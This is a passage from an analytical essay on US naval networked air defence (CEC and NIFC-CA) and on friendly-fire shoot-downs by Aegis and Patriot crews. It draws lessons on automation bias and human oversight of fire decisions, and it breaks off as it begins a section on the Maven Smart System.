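CEC can help a ship's own radar find a target sooner. A radar normally needs a strong echo, or several in a row, to register a target, because a lower threshold would cause too many false alarms. If another ship has already located the target, the radar can send a powerful beam to that exact spot and use a weaker echo. The crew can also fire using another unit's measurements instead of their own radar's, which the laboratory calls "engagement on remote data". NIFC-CA does this with an airborne sensor and a longer-ranged missile. The Navy was already testing defence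 beyond the horizon in the 1990s. *Mountain Top* (1997) describes a plan for aircraft, linked by CEC, to track a cruise missile and supply the radar beam for the interceptor to home in on.

CEC also helps identify objects. An operator on one ship can enter rules that every ship in the network applies. The rules use an object's speed, its position relative to borders and airways, and its friend-or-foe replies. During one firing test in 1994, the rules labelled most tracks "unknown assumed friendly", and the firing ship relabelled the target drone "unknown assumed enemy". The word "assumed" reminds operators that the label comes partly from a rule.

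Shared rules reduce the risk that one ship fires at something another ship has labelled friendly. But a bad rule, like a wrong entry in the F-35's mission data file, would mislabel the same object on every ship at once. False tracks also spread between ships. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a rate of false tracks that one ship can tolerate is often too high for a network, so CEC needs extra processing to remove them.

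The laboratory described remote engagement as "essentially transparent" to the operators and wrote that CEC needed no additional crew. Evaluations with a battle group had found that it reduced the existing operators' workload, though the laboratory gave no figures. But if a track from a distant aircraft looks like one from the ship's own radar, an operator may not consider how the remote data could be wrong. The crew can open a display that shows which sensors contribute to a track, its history and the rules in force, but they are more likely to do so with eight minutes left than with one.

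### Who authorises the shot

*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (2020), from the same laboratory, divides the air defences of US warships into components that detect, control and engage. The control components "identify the targets and make the decisions to engage", a definition that does not distinguish between the software and the people. On an Aegis ship, the division of work between them depends on how the captain has set up the system.

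Crews adjust their combat systems by entering what the Navy calls doctrine, a set of rules for how the computer should react to different threats. A Navy specification for ships' technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, covers doctrine and the manual, semiautomatic and automatic ways of assigning a weapon to a threat. A computer can assign a weapon automatically and still wait for permission to fire it. Leaving such combinations aside, the settings work roughly as follows.

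| Setting | What the computer does | Who authorises fire |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and shows them to the crew, who choose the target and weapon | The captain, or an officer with the captain's authority, for each target |
| Semiautomatic | Also ranks the threats and proposes a weapon for each | The captain, or an officer with the captain's authority, for each target |
| Automatic | Selects threats that match the doctrine and fires at them | The captain, in advance, by approving the doctrine and the use of this setting; the crew can still stop it |

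That officer is usually the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defence from its combat centre. In the course slides *Battle Orders*, the Navy advises future captains to set out in writing how much latitude this officer has to release weapons. Two ships with identical computers may therefore leave the decision to different people.

The manual and semiautomatic settings keep a human in the loop. Aegis can switch quickly from the automatic setting back to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are flying in the area it defends, as Work noted in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021).

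Christi Montgomery, a US Navy commander, thought the usual peacetime setting was too slow. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer *Nitze* in the South China Sea. The captain has set Aegis to require an operator's permission and used a key-operated switch to disable the missile launchers, which Montgomery calls standard procedure. Supersonic missiles arrive less than five seconds after the alarm, and the ship is lost. The scene is evidence only of what an experienced officer considered plausible, but the horizon formula supports the general point, since a missile at three times the speed of sound covers 28 kilometres in under 30 seconds.

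Montgomery's solution was to build more trust in automatic operation. An aircraft overhead offers an alternative, because a crew with several minutes of warning has time to keep a human in the loop. This is probably the best argument for NIFC-CA as an aid to human judgement.

Under NIFC-CA, the firing ship's crew still give the order to fire, but the track comes from another unit's aircraft, and an operator in a third unit may have entered the identification rules. The person who authorises fire may therefore rely on evidence and rules that nobody on board produced.

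### Tests at sea and in the desert

The first firings on remote data using CEC took place near Puerto Rico in June 1994, when one Aegis cruiser launched an SM-2 using another's radar. The first target was a drone at high altitude, which was fairly easy to hit, and the testers prevented the firing ship from using its own radar data. They then fired at sea-skimming drones behind heavy jamming. The laboratory reported that the missiles came close enough to destroy their targets "in almost all cases", but didn't give the number of shots or misses. Because the laboratory had helped design the system and ran the test, an independent count would be stronger evidence.

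The main published NIFC-CA tests took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where the Navy keeps a "Desert Ship", a building with a missile launcher and the fire-control equipment of an Aegis warship. On 21 September 2012, JLENS, an Army radar hanging from a large tethered balloon, tracked a drone that represented a cruise missile. CEC carried the data to the Desert Ship, which destroyed the drone with an SM-6, according to *Joint air defense test integrates Army and Navy systems* (Hamilton, 2012). This showed that Aegis could use a sensor from another service. However, a tethered balloon is much steadier than an aircraft, and the Army and Navy had been connecting the two systems since 2011.

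On 10 June 2015, the Navy first used an airborne sensor and an SM-6 against a supersonic target, which represented a fast aircraft. Anant Patel, the programme's deputy manager, said all earlier NIFC-CA targets had been subsonic (Hamilton, 2015, *Navy integrated test intercepts high-speed target at White Sands Missile Range*). The test needed about 300 people and almost every major asset on the range. That is understandable for a missile test, but the conditions were quite unlike those of a surprise attack on a crew at the end of a watch.

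The F-35 first took part in a live-fire NIFC-CA test on 12 September 2016. An unmodified Marine Corps F-35B detected a target beyond the Desert Ship's horizon and sent the data through its Multifunction Advanced Data Link, according to NAVSEA's *Navy Conducts First Live Fire NIFC-CA Test with F-35* (2016). A ground station relayed the data to the Desert Ship, which destroyed the target with an SM-6. CSIS's *F-35, SM-6 Participate in Navy Cruise Missile Defense Test* identified the target as a stand-in for a cruise missile. Lieutenant Colonel Richard Rusnok, who led the F-35B detachment, called the test "the start of our exploration". The test proved that the systems were compatible, which the Navy described as its aim, but it didn't show that a ship at sea could receive the F-35's link without the ground station.

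None of the three desert tests seriously examined the crew's part of the job. The range had cleared the area beforehand. In 2012 it closed a highway and part of a national monument, and in 2015 ranchers left their land. Everybody knew the drone was the target. A crew in the Persian Gulf would have to distinguish the target from airliners, friendly jets and the aircraft of countries not at war. CEC's 1994 trials off Virginia came closer, since the ships had to track objects in the crowded air corridor along the US east coast, but they did so without firing.

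### Deployment, test reports and combat

The carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts took NIFC-CA on its first deployment in March 2015, three months before the supersonic test. The year before, Admiral Jonathan Greenert, then head of the Navy, had said the Navy was putting the concept into practice. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tying USAF, Navy Nets Together* that Navy and Air Force exercises were already using parts of it, but that wider integration with the Air Force "needs to be better". The Navy has since equipped more destroyers for NIFC-CA and considered adding the carrier-based F-35C and the F/A-18 Super Hornet as sensors, according to Warrior Maven's *Navy Ship Cruise Missile Defense to Use F-35C*.

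CEC is now widespread. Kunstmann (2025), in *Cooperative Engagement Capability*, lists versions for carriers, selected Aegis cruisers and destroyers, both current types of Hawkeye and a mobile, land-based Marine Corps unit. Kunstmann, writing for the Navy centre that oversees the software, credits CEC with better decision and reaction times. An older Navy presentation, NAVSEA's *Cooperative Engagement Capability*, also lists "decision-making time" as a benefit. Neither source gives a figure. The horizon formula makes it plausible that crews get more warning, but it does not show whether they make better decisions with it.

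In fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) had too little data to judge whether CEC was effective on Aegis ships, according to its report *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*. The Navy had also not acted on a 2020 recommendation to test the E-2D's version of CEC. This gap is serious because the E-2D is NIFC-CA's usual airborne sensor. In a December 2023 test with a *Zumwalt*-class destroyer, a supporting unit's equipment failed, so the testers could not evaluate how well CEC distributed data.

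In March 2025 the cruiser *Chosin* and the destroyer *Mustin* practised tracking targets together over CEC. The exercises "revealed performance issues of both Aegis and CEC", according to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, which doesn't explain what they were. Mechanical problems on the *Chosin* shortened the test. DOT&E also continued to find unreliable hardware and unstable software in the ship's main radar and in the Aegis displays that show the crew the network's tracks. It expects to issue a full, classified assessment after testing ends in fiscal year 2027. These reports cover only parts of NIFC-CA, but they are a good reason not to treat three successful shots in the desert as proof that the whole network works reliably at sea.

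Aegis ships have fought often since late 2023. In *Admiral* (Vergun, 2024), Rear Admiral Fred Pyle said that crews in the Red Sea were working within range of enemy weapons and had to "get it right every single time". *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) reports that the Navy and Lockheed Martin sent the destroyers software updates based on those attacks. The SM-6 also had its first reported combat use in the Red Sea, apparently against a ballistic missile, according to TWZ's *Navy's SM-6 Missile Used In Combat*.

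This is not evidence that anyone used NIFC-CA, because a ballistic missile climbs high above the horizon, where the ship's own radar can detect it. The Navy later published how many missiles of each type its ships had fired in the Red Sea, but those counts don't show whose radar guided them. Aegis and its interceptors drew attention again during Operation Epic Fury against Iran in 2026. Military Times' *US Navy to integrate PAC-3 MSE interceptor missile with Aegis Combat System* (2026) reported plans to add the interceptor from the Army's Patriot system, and concern about using missiles worth roughly $4 million against drones costing about $35,000. It did not mention NIFC-CA. The Navy does not appear to have confirmed publicly that a ship has destroyed anything in combat using only an aircraft's data.

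Operations in the Red Sea show how useful early warning can be when a missile isn't the best answer. Captain Marvin Scott, who commanded the carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower*'s air group, said in Janes' *USN relies more on carrier air wing and non-kinetic operations to counter* that ships at first dealt with drones mostly by firing SM-2s and SM-6s. Fighters flying ahead of the ships later took over part of the work. A fighter needs time to reach a drone, so somebody has to detect the drone well before it crosses the ship's horizon.

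### When the link fails

A ship that relies on an aircraft's radar also needs a connection to the aircraft, and CEC requires a line of sight. For an aircraft at 9,000 metres and an antenna 20 metres above the water, the horizon formula gives a limit of about 409 kilometres. Other units can relay the data further if they are in the right place.

CEC was designed to resist jamming. Its antennas send narrow beams at one another, and the signal is spread over a wide band of frequencies, which makes it harder to drown out. Each unit uses a precise clock to determine when to point at which partner. If a connection breaks, the others find a new route automatically. The laboratory reported that the network kept running under severe jamming in 1994. The ships also kept track of targets that jammers were hiding, because a jammer that blinds one radar may not blind another in a different position. The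 results are encouraging, but the jammers represented threats that planners foresaw in the early 1990s, and opponents have since had three decades to study the problem.

If the E-2D is the only aircraft that can detect the target, and an enemy shoots it down or forces it to retreat, the network has no measurements to reroute. Rear Admiral Jon Hill, who ran the Navy's programme office for integrated warfare systems, said at the event USNI News covered that "we're sensor-poor" in every such network he looked at. The Navy therefore wanted to add the F-35 and other aircraft.

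If the link fails before launch, the crew is back to 28 kilometres and 92 seconds of warning. If it fails while an interceptor is in the air, the missile may be wasted, because the ship can't correct the interceptor's course if the target turns unseen. A captain used to eight minutes of warning may also have kept Aegis on a setting suited to that. The crew would then have to notice the loss and decide whether to switch to automatic when they have the least time to think.

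### The "kill web" and human-machine teaming

Rear Admiral Mike Manazir, the deputy chief of naval operations for warfare systems, did the most to connect the Navy's networks with human-machine teaming. In his 2016 NDIA slides, *Defining the Problem*, he asked whether new technology could speed up the observe and orient phases of the OODA loop. Below the question he listed "man-machine teaming" and "netted capabilities", which would "enable greater speed of decision". He put the loop on a slide with the words "'Third Offset' mindset".

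Manazir also wanted to turn the "kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it, into a "kill web". USNI News reported him as saying that surface ships and submarines had separate kill chains, and that connecting all their sensors and weapons would make the combined system harder to break. An aircraft might supply data to whichever ship or submarine was best placed to fire. NIFC-CA is an early and fairly limited example, since it connects a few kinds of sensor to one family of missiles.

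In the same talk, Manazir suggested that a machine could do "the OO part of the OODA loop" while a person did the deciding and acting. But he was speaking about unmanned systems, and the reporter brought in NIFC-CA as the Navy's more mature network. NIFC-CA is not mentioned in Manazir's slides or in Work's December 2015 speech. Calling it an example of human-machine teaming is therefore an inference from what Manazir said about networks in general.

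The inference is reasonable. NIFC-CA fits Work's definition of human-machine collaboration, because machines gather and combine the data and a person then decides. It fits Manazir's division of labour less well, because the network is very good at observing but does only part of the orienting. It can give the crew an object's precise position and its speed, and can apply rules to suggest a label. People must judge what the object is doing there and whether it intends to attack. Some of the crew's help also comes from people, since the crew can radio the operators aboard the E-2D.

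The extra distance makes targets harder to identify in one respect. An object that crosses the ship's horizon 5 metres above the waves, heading straight for the ship at 300 metres per second, is almost certainly a missile, though the crew have little time to respond. An aircraft 300 kilometres away could be a bomber about to launch missiles, a patrol plane or an airliner with a broken transponder. Patel told Hamilton that NIFC-CA allows the Navy "to worry about the archer, instead of the arrows". That makes military sense because one bomber may carry several missiles, but the launcher is usually a crewed aircraft and may not have fired yet.

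The crew can use the added minutes to try to resolve such doubts by watching whether the aircraft follows an airway, calling it on the radio, asking the E-2D's operators what they have noticed, or sending a fighter to look. They can also fire sooner, while the aircraft is further away, relying on a track from a single distant radar and a label assigned by a shared rule.

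## Shoot-downs by Aegis and Patriot crews, and experiments on trust in machines

Crews have fired on the wrong aircraft in circumstances much like these. Aegis cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and a US Navy jet in 2024. In 2003, crews of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft, shot down a British jet and an American one. People decided to fire in all four cases, and official investigations later examined what they had believed and why.

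### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later, two SM-2 missiles from the cruiser destroyed the airliner, which had about 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers thought he was firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter.

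Aegis had recorded the radar data and much of what the operators did at their consoles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares these recordings with the crew's testimony. Times below are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
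| 06:47 | New track 47 miles away, with a friend-or-foe reply in Mode III | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet and climbing, Mode III only | The identification supervisor sees a Mode II reply and reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet and climbing | Rogers tells his superiors he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raises a hand |
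| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet and climbing | Warnings by radio go unanswered, but Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet and climbing | Soon afterwards, an operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet and climbing | Two missiles leave the ship |

The F-14 report came from the ship's friend-or-foe equipment. Mode II is for military aircraft, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but his interrogator did not follow a selected track and kept picking up replies from around the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground probably sent the Mode II signal, which unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried to the ship. Aegis never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner's track. But the supervisor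 announced his reading over the ship's internal circuit, another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screens, and several people then treated the identification as settled.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The console of the operator who made them should have shown the altitude rising steadily. Three colleagues agreed with him, though it isn't clear that they reached this conclusion independently. Rogers's adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the console in front of him, and later said he had "no reason to doubt" people he had worked with. Rogers was watching the large screens, which could not show altitude in real time. After the engagement, the crew reported that the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet. The tapes show that it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell towards the sea.

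Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The story was fairly convincing because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and the aircraft was heading for the ship during a gunfight. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable the crew had. It was also more than 3 miles from the centre of its air corridor, which was 20 miles wide but appeared on the large screen as a single line.

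Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds to sort this out between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. Meanwhile, a jammed gun forced the ship into a violent turn that threw books and equipment to the floor of the combat centre. Aegis could not have given him much more warning, because it detected the airliner as soon as the plane took off. A network like NIFC-CA provides extra minutes only when the aircraft starts a long way off.

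The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might have held his fire if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that either the altitude or the F-14 label had been decisive, since an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship from a military airfield would still have counted as a possible attacker.

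The captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and two of his crew took it for a regular airline flight. This is some evidence against Crowe's view, but the aircraft was not heading for *Sides*, so the frigate's captain had less reason to be alarmed.

The evidence also doesn't show that Aegis would have held fire on its automatic setting. Its altitude data were right, but it could not identify aircraft types, and the track was already labelled "assumed enemy". The US military was investigating itself when it cleared Rogers and blamed Iran, but its reading of the tapes is credible because it contradicts the testimony of its own sailors.

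### Two Patriot shoot-downs in 2003

Patriot's computer classifies an object by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it replies to friend-or-foe queries. Late on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent to an air base in Kuwait. The computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft, got no reply and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen.

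The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains how the computer could confuse a jet with a missile. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and no warning of it appeared in the cockpit. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, would have prevented the engagement. Coalition aircraft also used the simpler Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

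The inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their unit had shot down an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which may well have strengthened their confidence in the system.

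US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including Patriot's criteria, the crew's training and the rules of engagement. The British account is more convincing because a failed transponder alone does not make a jet look like a missile.

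Automation bias only partly describes this case. It is strongest where people ignore evidence against the machine, and this crew had very little such evidence. They received no reply, but a real missile would not have replied either. They accepted a label they could not check, as their training and rules encouraged them to.

A very accurate classifier can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a computer mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as an anti-radiation missile. An air campaign of 40,000 friendly flights would then produce four false alarms. If the enemy fired only one such missile and the computer identified it correctly, four of the five alarms would be false. A crew told only that the computer was right 99.99% of the time would be badly misled about how far to trust an alarm. This is why the British inquiry's criticism of Patriot's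 criteria matters. The inquiry wanted them based on the missiles known to be a threat from Iraq, so that fewer friendly jets would match.

On 2 April 2003 two batteries and a command centre made a similar error about a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the centre, which recorded it as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also mistook it for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery's own position. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

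The connection between the units worked, but it made matters worse. Both batteries used Patriot, so if one misidentified a jet, the other was likely to do the same. Their agreement was much weaker evidence than two independent reports would have been, just as two F-35 sensors that use the same faulty data file can give the same wrong label. Central Command's summary did not explain why the jet looked like a missile.

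Operators of one Patriot battery wondered whether the targets their system showed were real, according to a press account reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The system had displayed "spurious targets" labelled as incoming ballistic missiles. But Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, thought operators had too much confidence in Patriot's ability to choose targets, according to SpaceNews. Both may be true, since one crew can learn to distrust the system while another has only seen it work.

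### USS *Gettysburg* in the Red Sea

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* was helping defend the carrier *Harry S. Truman* against the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the night of 21 December from the Navy's 152-page investigation. Times are again in GMT, and it was already 22 December in the Red Sea.

- At about 17:00 the carrier launched planned strikes.
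- From about 18:00 until just after 21:00, Link 16, the data link between the ships and jets, was down.
- The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. This surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.
- As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers aboard *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and two Super Hornets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown".
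- At 23:25 and 23:26 the cruiser fired an SM-2 at each of them. The crew of one jet ejected moments before the missile destroyed it. The other missile passed a plane's length or two behind its target.
- On the strike group's staff, a military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a supposed cruise missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

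The jet that *Gettysburg* hit was carrying fuel for other aircraft. The jet's crew watched the missile climb and at first assumed it was meant for a Houthi drone or cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The team in *Gettysburg*'s combat centre believed the jets were enemy anti-ship missiles, according to the investigation's findings reported in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

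"Unknown" is not a false label in the way that Patriot's "anti-radiation missile" was. The crew supplied the rest themselves, from the missing friend-or-foe replies, the recent Houthi attacks and the belief that their own jets were back on deck. How much a missing reply should count depends on whether the equipment works. Suppose that an enemy missile never replies, and that with working equipment a friendly jet fails to reply 2% of the time. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely to come from a missile. If the equipment is out of order a third of the time, the ratio falls to

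$$\frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.02}\approx 2.9$$

If one unknown object in ten is a missile, an object that doesn't reply has an 85% chance of being a missile when the equipment works, but only a 24% chance when the equipment is unreliable.

These figures are invented, but the crew had good reason to make a similar correction. Link 16 and the friend-or-foe system had been failing for weeks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account of the investigation in which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. Although the crew had only a short time to identify each aircraft, they had had weeks to learn that a missing reply meant little. Investigators nevertheless found an "expectation and false belief" that both Link 16 and the friend-or-foe system were working. Breaking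 Defense reported that they criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

The investigation mostly blamed Hodges and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. He lost his command in January 2025. The investigation also found that others could have prevented the shoot-down. *Gettysburg* and *Truman* had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and a strike group official complained that their joint training rushed through a list without leaving time to fix what went wrong. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the combined risk of poor equipment and inexperience.

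Aegis itself had deficiencies, which the Navy spent $55 million correcting after the incident, The Aviationist reported. The Navy also redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, so the public version may understate technical faults. The case is a warning for NIFC-CA because a crew firing far beyond the horizon depends on data links both to find the enemy and to know where their own aircraft are.

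### Experiments on relying on machines

Telling crews in general to trust machines more would have helped the crew of *Vincennes*, whose consoles showed the aircraft climbing, but not the Patriot crews, who already trusted their machines. People need to be able to tell when the machine is wrong, and experiments can measure this ability more directly than investigations can.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft in a simulated military task, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and participants'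 self-confidence also made a difference.

This suggests but does not establish that a short introduction to a system could be worse than none, which is worrying if an army sends newly trained operators to war. Horowitz and Kahn could randomly assign the source of the advice but not how much people already knew about AI, and people who know a lot about AI may also differ in education or caution.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues measured performance instead of trust. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, human-AI combinations performed an average of 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat people by 0.46 standard deviations when they were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, and deciding whether an aircraft is hostile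 is that kind of task.

A little algebra shows why helping a good machine is so difficult. Suppose there are two possible answers and the machine is right with probability $a$. A person overrides its wrong answers with probability $c$ and its right answers with probability $f$. Together they are right with probability

$$a(1-f)+(1-a)c$$

This is better than the machine alone only if

$$\frac{c}{f}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

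If a machine is right 95% of the time, a person overseeing it improves the results only if they are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. Someone who overrides 2% of the right answers would have to override more than 38% of the wrong ones. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the same person would make the results worse even if they caught every error.

This counts all mistakes equally, which a commander should not do. Shooting down an airliner and failing to stop a missile are both disasters, but a navy might reasonably accept a few more missed threats to avoid killing passengers. A person who can only veto a shot may therefore be worth having even if the person and machine together are right less often overall. The experiments cannot settle how many missed threats to accept, because that is a political and moral choice.

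It is hard to know how far these experimental results apply to trained crews, who know their equipment better than survey participants do and practise together. But the Army had taught the Patriot crews to trust the system, and the crew of *Vincennes* had to deal with noise, fear and a simultaneous battle. Experiments usually test one person at a time, so they miss how a wrong report can spread through a crew, as it did in the combat centre of *Vincennes*. They also need the machine to make enough errors for researchers to count, while a real crew may see none for months and become less watchful than the volunteers.

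The investigations have the opposite weakness. They describe trained crews in real danger, but only when something went wrong. US ships in the Persian Gulf issued 150 radio challenges in the month before the *Vincennes* incident, two of them to airliners, and nobody held a formal inquiry into how those crews got it right. We can therefore learn from the four shoot-downs how such errors happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often they happen.

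Tests with serving personnel could help to close this gap. The US Air Force's DASH experiments involved serving personnel, but they tested planning rather than the identification of aircraft by crews under attack. A good test would put complete crews in a simulator with a machine that made only rare errors, and give them about a minute to decide.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

All the investigations recommended better training or implied a need for it. After *Vincennes*, Fogarty wanted missile exercises in which some of the target drones would fly like airliners, close to simulated attackers. The British inquiry into the Tornado criticised training that concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. These are sensible ideas, but the *Vincennes* crew had already practised picking out attacking aircraft from normal traffic near Clark Air Base in the Philippines, less than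 two months before the incident. None of the investigations compared crews with and without a given kind of training.

Changes to displays can prevent specific errors. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and an interrogator that follows the selected track. Crowe suggested a simple "ascending" or "descending" marker. Somebody might have questioned the F-14 label if it had come with a note that it was based on a brief Mode II reply that Aegis had never matched to the track.

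But showing uncertainty would not have settled what Rogers should do. Crowe argued that an aircraft Rogers could not identify would have remained a possible attacker. A display of uncertainty helps most when the crew still have time to check again, or when their orders specify how sure they must be before firing.

It may be more useful to tell people when their equipment has failed. After the Tornado was lost, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a friend-or-foe check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every type of failure. The Ministry of Defence was making these changes by May 2004. Either change could have alerted the crew, who would then have known to use the procedures for returning without friend-or-foe equipment. However, an aircraft's equipment can still fail after a successful check.

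A second person can also check the evidence before a shot. Crowe wanted a senior officer on *Vincennes* to confirm any report that changed the tactical picture just as the captain was about to fire, which in this case meant glancing at a console. The Navy likewise found a lack of "forceful backup" aboard *Gettysburg*, according to Janes. But an officer on *Vincennes* did speak up about a commercial aircraft, and the only recorded response was Rogers raising his hand. Such a check works only if somebody has the duty to resolve the doubt and the two people are not relying on the same bad report.

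In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Pfaff, a researcher at the US Army War College, argues that armed forces should judge the whole arrangement of people, tools, data and procedures by its "cognitive fit" with the environment, instead of asking only whether the AI is reliable. He asks whether the system presents relevant information accurately and intelligibly, whether the people and machines produce plausible explanations from it, and whether the results lead to timely decisions and corrections when things change.

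On *Vincennes*, the answer to the first question was partly no, because Aegis had the right altitude but did not display it where Rogers was looking. The crew also failed on the second, because they explained away evidence that the aircraft was climbing. *Gettysburg*'s crew did badly on the third, because weeks of failures should have changed how they interpreted a missing reply but apparently did not.

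Pfaff takes a distinction between "puzzles" and "mysteries" from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, which more data can help find, while a mystery has no objectively correct answer. He thinks reliability is a good enough standard for a machine that classifies vehicles, because people can in principle check its answers and retrain it. Enemy intentions and plans of action are mysteries, and for these he wants designs that preserve human judgement and make uncertainty visible.

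The shoot-downs show a limit to this division. Whether an object is a Tornado or a missile is clearly a puzzle, but the Patriot crew could not solve it within a minute. A tool for such a crew has to suit the time available as well as the type of question. That might mean narrower criteria, or a rule to wait a few more seconds when the threat allows it.

Pfaff also draws on an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. The algebra above similarly implies that the better the machine, the more selective its human partner has to be. Neither shows that a less reliable machine would be safer overall, because a system that fails often keeps its operators alert but also gives them more errors to catch.

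Pfaff's article is an argument and reports no trial in which units designed for cognitive fit outperformed others. It also gives no threshold for when a system fits well enough to use. Pfaff compares trust in such a system to trust in one's own senses, and observes that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. That may be a fair standard for a headquarters that can revise its plan the next day, but it is far too lenient for an air-defence crew, who cannot undo the mistake of shooting down an airliner.

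## Maven Smart System: finding and assigning targets from a headquarters

The main problem for a commander's staff is the amount of material. Unlike the Patriot crews, the staff seldom has to decide within a minute. Before a general can order an attack, somebody has to find the target among thousands of images, identify it, check that the law and the orders allow an attack, make sure no friendly troops are nearby, choose a weapon and send the details to the unit that will fire. These steps, the strike and the assessment that follows make up what soldiers call the targeting cycle. The staff plans deliberate targeting in advance and uses dynamic targeting for targets it had not planned for.

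US headquarters now do much of the work of finding and assigning targets in Maven Smart System (Maven), which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

### From drone video to a command platform

Maven grew out of the Third Offset Strategy. In 2016 Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, joined Work's strategy team and argued that it should focus on artificial intelligence. The next year Work put him in charge of a small group that became known as Project Maven, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

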